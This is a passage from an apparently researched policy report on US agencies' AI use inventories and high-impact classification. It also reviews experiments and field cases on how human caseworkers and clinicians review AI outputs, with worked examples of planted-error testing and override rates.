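An agency can comply by fixing a system, switching it off or changing its label. Outsiders often can't tell whether a new label is justified, because the risk depends largely on how staff use the product. Energy's decision may have been reasonable if staff used Copilot only to draft emails. But VA's inspector general found clinicians using general-purpose chatbots, including Microsoft's, to write medical notes.

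Agencies had also had more than a year to prepare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that M-25-21 kept many of the practices the Biden administration introduced in March 2024.

### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finally published an update to its AI inventory in July. The update generally filled in the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), but some of the other changes were odd.

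Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an app that travellers use to identify themselves. It gave no reason and deleted the app's published safeguard information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, although the Department of Homeland Security said the tool had become operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields. A pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration, and the inventory contains no explanation of how a tool that had been running for months qualified.

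Other changes made the list more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration added the high-impact label to a screening tool and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process was not applicable. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet in use, but later disclosed that it had been operating since June 2025.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a model it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people waiting in the community for their immigration cases were to disappear. Retiring the model did not help anyone it had scored wrongly during those seven years.

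The public still can't tell whether DHS's systems had the safeguards between April and July. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), in January ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process for Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. If those gaps remained on 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app.

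The Department of Justice still hadn't published its update when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) appeared, though some of the other late agencies had. The FBI's January entries listed nine high-impact systems in use, with none of the required safeguards complete. Its Chief AI Officer said the bureau had approved 139 AI uses and had disclosed 50. The FBI plans to add the new ones to the next annual inventory, so the public may not hear of a system until many months after its approval.

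### Tools that shape a case from below the threshold

Agencies across the government listed 110 systems as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS's January list included 46 of these in active use, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. The usual reason for deciding a system was not high-impact was that it only supported a decision.

One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only standardised addresses and that these aren't a principal basis for any decision. An officer decides whom to arrest, but if ELITE extracts an outdated address from an old warrant, officers may go to the home of a family that has recently moved in.

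Summaries raise the same problem. Suppose an AI tool condenses a disability claimant's 300-page file to two pages and leaves out a consultant's letter that is the best evidence for the claim. The caseworker reads the summary, checks a few of the pages it cites and refuses the claim. She made the decision and can give reasons for it, but she never saw the letter.

A tool that ranks claims can affect people without influencing the outcome of their claims. If it puts the claims that look simplest first, someone with an irregular work history may wait two months longer than others for a decision. M-25-21 recognises that risks can arise when AI only informs a decision or works in the background, but its mandatory safeguards apply only to systems that pass the principal-basis test.

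### The exemption for hiring tools

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI generally isn't high-impact when it helps evaluate job applicants. Such AI can summarise an applicant's record and recommend whether to hire them, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026) reports the main condition: the deciding official must independently review the underlying record and not rely solely on the summary.

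OPM argues that an official who reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision. It says this differs from exempting a tool merely because a person oversees it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter about such arguments.

OPM has described how a good official would use the tool, but the exemption depends on officials working that way. With 400 applicants, reading every record would take up much of the time the tool was meant to save. If the official starts to rely on the summaries instead, the AI becomes a principal basis for the decisions, and the agency may already have skipped the testing and monitoring that could have revealed the change.

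ICE had used a similar tool, which scored applicants' résumés with OpenAI's GPT-4. In January it listed the tool and classed it as high-impact. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool at ICE sent recruits to offices without proper training, though it isn't clear whether this was the same tool. ICE had retired the listed tool by July.

Defenders of the principal-basis test can fairly argue that a wider test would create too much paperwork for agencies. Almost every case file passes through some software, and tools such as spell-checkers don't need an impact assessment. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, thinks agencies had already been too cautious about AI in hiring.

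Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, prefers to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers much easier to determine. Her test would need an exception for clerical tools, and the EU's experience with its exemption for preparatory tasks suggests that agencies would argue about that too. It would at least cover tools that summarise or rank named people. The added burden on agencies would be modest because, as OPM reminds them, a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a system.

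Most systems that agencies had already flagged have stayed flagged. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those previously classed as affecting rights or safety, agencies kept 175 in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies cited the principal-basis test for more than half of the downgrades. They added the high-impact label to eight other systems.

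### What auditors found at the Small Business Administration

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long had doubts about the inventories. It reviewed 23 civilian agencies and told 15 to complete or correct their inventories. It also recommended that the Department of Homeland Security verify its entries before submitting them, and that recommendation was still open in early 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, didn't publish its first AI inventory until March 2026, although the requirement dates back to 2020. Officials couldn't explain the delay, citing staff turnover and missing documentation. The SBA had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting,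 GAO finds*. An unpublished list from 2024 contained 21 uses.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused its AI in March 2025 to review it against new policies. The pause did not cover work that became seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the SBA define who is responsible for its AI inventory and record its decisions. The SBA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

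In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported a more serious omission from the agency's inventory, a pilot model for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers maintained that the model wasn't high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact supports that view, because it includes both loans and fraud detection.

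The model was a pilot, so it might have been exempt from the safeguards anyway, but OMB expects agencies to list pilots in their inventories. A borrower it flagged could have searched the SBA's inventory and concluded that no AI was involved. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for finding high-impact systems. It also agreed to convene its AI governance board, which had not yet met.

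### Missing records at the tax agency

Systems correctly labelled high-impact can also have gaps in their documentation. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audited five such systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its cases. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. Staff said they had checked data quality for all five, but only one had records of the tests.

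The IRS may well have done the checks, but without records, nobody can tell whether a taxpayer came under scrutiny because of her return or a fault in the data. The agency agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026.

The audit also casts doubt on the public totals. In December 2025 the IRS had 225 AI uses on its own list, but the government-wide inventory shows 129 for the whole Treasury Department, including the IRS. The inventory also shows four high-impact systems for the department, one fewer than the inspector general examined at the IRS alone. Different counting rules, such as the bulk reporting of commercial software, may explain part of the gap in the totals, but not the missing high-impact system, because agencies must list high-impact systems individually. The IRS may have changed a system's label between the two counts.

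### How Canada and the UK do it

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or assist the officials who make them, including systems that only follow written rules. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it an impact level from I to IV, based on how much harm it could do. At levels I and II, where the effects are small or easy to reverse, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part in the process and make the final decision.

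This approach is better than the American test because it covers the program that stops payments under a simple earnings rule, and because a department can't avoid the directive by saying that its tool only assists. But requiring a person to make the final decision doesn't ensure that they have the time or information to change it.

Sanders and Schneier, in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), praise Canada for requiring a detailed account of risks and benefits and consultation with some of the people concerned. They would add a public comment period. Canada also launched a register of AI uses in 2025, which they describe as similar to the American one. Most descriptions in the American register are about a sentence long, which they find too short to judge the uses by.

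The UK requires government departments to publish transparency records for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. "Significant influence" should cover more tools than "a principal basis" does. The records can be much more detailed than an American inventory entry. The record for the Universal Credit Advances model explains who checks a flagged request, what that person can see and how a claimant can challenge a refusal.

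That record is dated December 2025, about three years after DWP apparently began using the model, so a claimant who was refused an advance in 2023 had no such explanation. As in the US, the public can't tell how many tools departments have failed to record, and may learn of them only through an audit, a leak or a lawsuit.

### Whether anyone checked the decision

Even a complete inventory wouldn't show whether anyone checked a particular decision. An agency reports that a system has a fail-safe or that staff have been trained, but the safeguard fields don't cover how many outputs staff reviewed, how long they spent on each or how many they changed. A benefits office whose caseworkers read every flagged file could submit the same entry as one whose caseworkers approve each flag in ten seconds.

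Audits go further than inventories because an inspector general can ask for the documents behind an entry. But at the IRS, the reported findings concern records about the models, not how examiners handled individual tax returns. To check whether a caseworker properly considered a single stopped payment, an auditor would need the claim's file, the score or summary the caseworker saw, and a log of what the caseworker opened and changed. Agencies could publish yearly totals from such logs for each system without revealing anyone's case, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to.

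## Experiments on people who review AI output

A log can record that a caseworker cleared a fraud flag, but not whether she was right to. In an experiment, researchers can tell whether a reviewer was right because they know which outputs are wrong. Most participants have been volunteers or professionals from outside government, but a few experiments have tested officials.

### Dutch civil servants and police officers

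Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who learned it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than the others in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904, so neither experiment showed excessive trust in machines.

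The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern, so the evidence of selective adherence comes from the general public. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch childcare benefits, and the authors suggest that this had made officials more alert to the danger. The civil servants may have been more careful only because of the scandal, or they may usually be more careful than the public.

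In a survey experiment with a mock algorithm, 124 police officers tended to follow the algorithm when it agreed with what they already thought, though they didn't follow it blindly. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant is in the same position when a fraud flag arrives, because the flag confirms her suspicion and gives her little reason to look further.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

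The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a larger group, although they worked in human resources and banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

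One group decided without AI advice. A second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

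Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias. So biased advice can change who gets the job even when people ignore much of it.

The incentives probably mattered, because most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. In interviews and workshops with 13 participants afterwards, people put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight can't prevent discrimination by itself and may even perpetuate it.

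People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Participants followed the severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. When candidates are equally good, following the AI feels harmless, and reviewers can't spot the bias in any single file because it shows up only across many choices.

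### Clinicians given wrong advice

Clinicians diagnose less accurately with a wrong AI than with none. In a 2023 randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause of a patient's acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

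Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they were shown a deliberately biased model's output. It still fell by 9.1 points when they could also see the model's highlighting, and the difference could easily be chance. The highlighting should have revealed the bias, because it often marked parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the illness.

In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. All 44 had already taken a course of about 20 hours on using such models and checking their answers. The study can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but it does show that a course doesn't make reviewers safe from fluent mistakes. Veterans Affairs,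 whose clinicians paste notes into chatbots, relies on this kind of checking.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that results in minutes, marks and error rates can go on one scale. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

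People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether to pay a claim.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team whose work is in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

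| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that those who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

An agency would need to know which of these situations it is in, and often it can't. DWP, for example, evaluates its model against caseworkers' decisions, so its figures can't show whether the model or the caseworkers are more accurate.

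Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the data for this preprint, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

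Both analyses measure average performance, which isn't quite what oversight laws are meant to improve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which a person spots and stops a bad output, from synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. A reviewer working with an AI could fall short of synergy and still stop the few outputs that would have done the most harm. That depends on whether the errors are visible in the file, whether the reviewer can recognise them and whether stepping in works.

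### Explanations, training and deciding first

Several recent experiments test ways to improve reviewers' performance, with mixed results. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. None of the aids tested improved overall accuracy, though showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong. Letting them research the question online made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A caseworker who looks for evidence after seeing a fraud flag may similarly find support for the flag even when it is wrong.

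*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. Participants also accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correction themselves. That second finding creates a difficulty for the Global Privacy Assembly, which wants overseers to record why they reject an output. Tired caseworkers will accept more flags if rejecting one means writing a paragraph and accepting one takes only a click. An office could ask for a short reason for either decision.

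Explanations don't reliably help reviewers, though they are popular with regulators. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research on people, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A reviewer can quickly check a flag that reads "undeclared account, see page 4 of the bank statements", while a list of 30 weighted factors takes longer to check and mostly makes the score look well founded.

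According to the same summary, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation does reduce over-reliance. It takes longer, though, since the caseworker has to read the whole file first.

Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people to catch AI errors. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, researchers who want the EU to require tests of oversight report that people in their own experiment didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a worse effect from his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them the answer and later missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

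Training might work better if trainees were told when they had accepted a wrong AI output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. It also says that overriding the AI should not hurt an overseer's career, which training can't ensure.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than members of the public. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and the advice they received was randomly right or wrong. The paper attributes the difference to training in decision-making and in AI. Training may explain it, but so may the academy's careful selection of students, since attendance was not randomly assigned.

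### Why the results clash

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. In the Washington experiment, people copied a biased AI nine times in ten, while the Joint Research Centre found aversion to AI. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies were designed.

One difference between the studies is what they compared. The Dutch experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from an expert. By that measure, someone who accepted all advice from both would show no automation bias, though she would be a poor overseer. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received none, so they directly measured the damage done by the wrong advice.

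The studies also differ in their participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, to do unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies with experts doing realistic versions of their own work found weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants may have had no reason to check. These results are reassuring about experts, but less so about caseworkers whose offices reward them for finishing quickly.

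Some errors are also easier to spot than others. A picture of a sparrow labelled as an eagle is an obvious mistake, but racial bias across a set of equally qualified candidates is harder to notice, as is the error in a fraud flag based on a plausible but outdated address.

The two meta-analyses disagree on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while in 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. The later studies used generative AI, which can explain itself in sentences, and that could account for the change. But the 2026 finding is exploratory, and the systems that give explanations may be better in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions.

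An agency therefore can't look up its own reviewers' error rate in somebody else's experiment. It has to measure it.

### Planting errors in an agency's own queue

The Global Privacy Assembly calls planting wrong decisions "secret shopping", after the retail practice of sending in pretend customers. Its 2025 resolution gives the idea one sentence, but a benefits office could run such a test roughly like this:

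1. Take closed cases in which the right answer is well established, ideally because two experienced caseworkers reached it separately without seeing the model's output.
2. Attach wrong flags to some of them, of the kinds the model really produces. If it struggles with market traders' irregular income, some of the planted files should be market traders.
3. Attach correct flags to others. Without these, a caseworker who clears everybody would get a perfect score.
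4. Feed the files into the ordinary queue a few at a time, with the usual time limits. Tell staff that tests take place, but not which files are tests.
5. Block the planted decisions from taking effect, so that no real claimant loses or gains money.
6. Count the wrong flags that reviewers caught and the correct flags they reversed, and look at which kinds of error got past them.

The planted files should stay rare, because planting an error in every third file would make caseworkers unusually alert, and the office would learn little about how they normally review files. If one real flag in 20 is wrong, adding one planted error for every 100 real files raises the share of wrong flags only to about 6%.

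The test works even where caseworkers don't know a model is involved, as at DWP. The office would slip in files from claimants it knows to be honest and count how many the caseworkers refuse.

### Ten thousand flagged files

Suppose a model flags 10,000 files in a year, 500 of them wrongly. These figures are invented. In a test, caseworkers catch 62% of the wrong flags and wrongly reverse 3% of the correct ones.

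The caseworkers catch 310 of the 500 wrong flags and miss 190. They also reverse 3% of the 9,500 correct flags, which adds 285 new errors, so the office ends up with 475 errors instead of 500. At six minutes a file, the review takes 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one full-time employee.

The 3% rate causes many errors because it applies to so many files. Caseworkers must catch at least 286 wrong flags, or just over 57%, for review to reduce errors overall.

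Now suppose the 62% came from a test with 100 planted errors, of which caseworkers caught 62. The 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 52% to 71%. At 71%, the office would end the year with 430 errors, but at 52% it would end with 525, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. The office therefore can't tell from this test whether its reviewers help. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 57% to 67%, and the office could be fairly confident that review at least does no harm.

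The 3% needs testing as well. If it came from 1,000 planted correct flags, the interval would be roughly 2.1% to 4.3%, or about 200 to a little over 400 correct flags reversed each year. A small council couldn't run tests of this size alone, but several councils with the same software and similar workloads could pool their tests.

Counting all errors equally is also a choice. A wrong flag that gets through stops an innocent person's payment, and review cuts the number of these flags from 500 to 190. Each wrongly reversed flag pays someone who wasn't entitled to the money. An office might reasonably accept 285 undeserved payments to spare 310 honest claimants. On that view, the 1,000 hours are better spent than the net figure suggests, at a little over three hours for each claimant spared. But someone should make that choice openly, knowing these figures.

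### What the override rate hides

In this example, caseworkers change 595 of the 10,000 outputs, an override rate of just under 6%. The table shows two other groups of reviewers with the same rate.

| Reviewers | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags reversed | Total overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the example | 310 | 285 | 595 | 475 |
| A very good team | 450 | 145 | 595 | 195 |
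| People reversing flags at random | 30 | 565 | 595 | 1,035 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell these three offices apart. Appeals would help a little, because some claimants would complain when reviewers upheld a wrong flag. But hardly anybody appeals against an undeserved payment, so errors in claimants' favor would stay hidden.

Trends in the rate are also hard to interpret. If it falls from 6% to 3%, the model may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its output. The office needs files with known answers to tell which.

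### Which files reach a reviewer

An office can choose to review only the files that look doubtful. Suppose it picks out 2,000 of the 10,000 files, and these contain 300 of the 500 wrong flags. If the same caseworkers still catch 62% of wrong flags and reverse 3% of correct ones, they catch 186 wrong flags and reverse 51 correct ones. The office ends up with 365 errors and spends 200 hours, compared with 475 errors and 1,000 hours if it reviews every file. This is a bigger improvement than it could have achieved by training most of its staff.

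The override rate doubles to about 12%, although the reviewers have not improved. When an agency compares override rates between two offices, any difference may therefore reflect how the offices choose files.

The other 200 wrong flags, however, are in files that nobody opens, and the people affected can only appeal. If the choice of files is no better than chance, the 2,000 contain only 100 wrong flags, and review removes a net total of just five errors. So an office needs to test how it selects files. It could review a random sample of the files it left out, as the Texas Education Agency does for essays that its scoring engine marks.

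Sending people the outputs the AI is least sure about is a less dependable way to choose what they review than it sounds, because the number flagged can depend heavily on how the AI is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. The setups were about equally accurate, between 68.2% and 70.3%. A rule that sent any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41.0% under another. At those rates, with six minutes per flagged file, 10,000 files would require nine hours of review under the first setup and 410 hours under the second.

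Part of the gap comes from how Yorke extracted the scores, because in some setups the software read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An agency could make the same mistake and notice only that its reviewers had surprisingly little to do.

An office could instead run the model several times and review the files on which the answers differ. Yorke found that on 191 questions, about one in six, all eight setups agreed with one another but not with the human coders. This rule would never send those questions to a person. The study didn't include any reviewers, so it shows which outputs would be sent for review but not what reviewers would do with them.

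Reviewers also don't see the claims the model didn't flag. If the model misses a type of fraud, or a tool meant to identify people who need extra help misses some of them, even a perfect reviewer of flagged files can't correct the error.

### What experiments leave out

Participants in an experiment usually see a few dozen cases in about an hour. A caseworker may see thousands, most of them flagged correctly, and nobody has followed reviewers long enough to say what share of the errors she would still catch in her second year. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results don't cover longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills. Caseworkers who stop assessing claims from scratch may gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot a bad flag.

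The consequences also differ, since nobody in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost a job or went without rent because of a choice. Real consequences could make officials more careful than participants, or more defensive. A caseworker who wrongly clears a flag has her name on a fraudulent payment, while one who follows the flag can say that the system recommended it. Experimenters can pay participants for correct answers, but they can't easily recreate the pressure of working for a manager who dislikes overrides.

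Experiments also tend to remove help that reviewers have at work. A real caseworker can sometimes phone the claimant, ask a colleague or leave a puzzling file until the next morning.

A planted-error test keeps most of these conditions, so it reveals more about one office than a better-controlled study of strangers would. But staff who know about the tests may take more care while the tests last. The office can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. In 2020, Ofqual could have tested whether teachers caught wrongly calculated A-level grades without discovering that the method itself was unfair.

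## How caseworkers use AI scores in practice

Caseworkers have used scores to make decisions about real people for years, under pressures that experiments leave out. The table lists the main systems with some record of what staff did with the scores. The override figures aren't directly comparable because each agency counts something different.

| System | Period | Cases | How often staff departed from the output | What became of it |
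|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County's child welfare score, US | August 2016 to December 2017 | 11,802 calls, including some from before the tool | About 34% of calls labelled for mandatory investigation | Apparently still in use |
| Poland's profiling of jobseekers | 2014 to 2019 | Unemployed people nationwide | Allowed, but some managers discouraged it | Withdrawn |
| Spain's VioGén, for domestic violence | Since 2007 | More than 5 million assessments | About 5% | Still in use |
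| Amsterdam's Smart Check, for welfare applications | Pilot in 2023 | Nearly 1,600 applications | Unclear | Abandoned in November 2023 |
| UK Home Office's IPIC, for immigration cases | In use by 2025 | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | Subject of a complaint in August 2025 |
| DWP's model for Universal Credit advances | Since about 2022 | Withheld | Caseworkers never see the output | Still in use |

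### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child abuse hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. One model estimates the chance that the county will later place a child in foster care, and another the chance that somebody will call about the child again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the family. A worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If any child scores 18 or more for foster care, the call gets a "mandatory" label, and the worker can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

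A software fault then showed staff the wrong scores for some families, creating a test that no agency could ethically have run on purpose. The database had wrongly returned zeros for parts of these families' histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores the fault had lowered and about 30% of the rest. The county offered services to more than half of the families it visited whose scores had been lowered, compared with 15% of the other families it visited in that range. The extra visits therefore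 seem to have gone mostly to families the county thought needed help.

A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. Even a score based on the right data could have been inaccurate for the child.

Staff also corrected individual calls without exposing the underlying fault. The screen showed a score but none of the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the zeros if it had shown the data. But the researchers also suspect that staff who saw a neat summary of the data might have stopped checking the original records.

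### What staff did to the racial gap

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that child welfare staff in Allegheny County made less racially unequal decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. After the county sent corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for 35,697 children and confirmed the main finding. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

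The gap was already only 7.8 points before the tool was introduced (50.5% versus 42.7%). Staff kept the algorithm from widening the gap but barely narrowed it.

The comparison also depends on which rule the algorithm would have followed. Investigating every high-risk child would have required many more investigations than staff carried out. A stricter rule, under which only children with mandatory scores were investigated, would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7 percentage-point gap is still larger than the gap in staff decisions, so the main finding holds.

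The original paper also found that the algorithm alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. Accuracy is a doubtful measure here anyway, because an investigation can itself lead to the foster placement that the model predicts, and because staff were deciding whether a family needed a visit, not predicting foster care.

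The county still seems to use the tool, since Santoro described it in the present tense in March 2026.

### A randomised trial of a similar score

Unlike the Allegheny studies, a randomised trial in another American county can show whether children were better off because of such a tool. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection teams access to a similar score for a random selection of reported families. The whole trial covered 4,681 cases. The score estimated the risk that the county would place a child in foster care within two years, and teams could ignore it without anyone's approval.

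Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more families, or even more families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score freed them from searching through a family's history, so they could think about what had changed since the last report. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases.

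The teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this result is less certain than the one on injuries.

The trial compared people who had the score with people who didn't. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. The trial is good evidence for giving teams the score, but the evidence that their judgment improved on it is somewhat weaker because it comes from simulations.

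### Polish job centres

Poland's profiling system shows that staff can dislike a score and still leave it unchanged. According to GISWatch, the algorithm gave each piece of information about a jobseeker 0 to 8 points and used the total to put the person into one of three profiles. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had little chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there.

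In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides, so an adviser who accepted a profile didn't necessarily agree with it.

Advisers also entered the information themselves. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and an adviser who thought the likely result unfair could have chosen a different answer. The records would then show that she had accepted the profile, although she had effectively changed it.

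A later government withdrew the system after Poland's constitutional court ruled against it. The court objected mainly on procedural grounds, because parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use. It didn't rule on whether the profiles were any good.

### Spain's 95% acceptance rate

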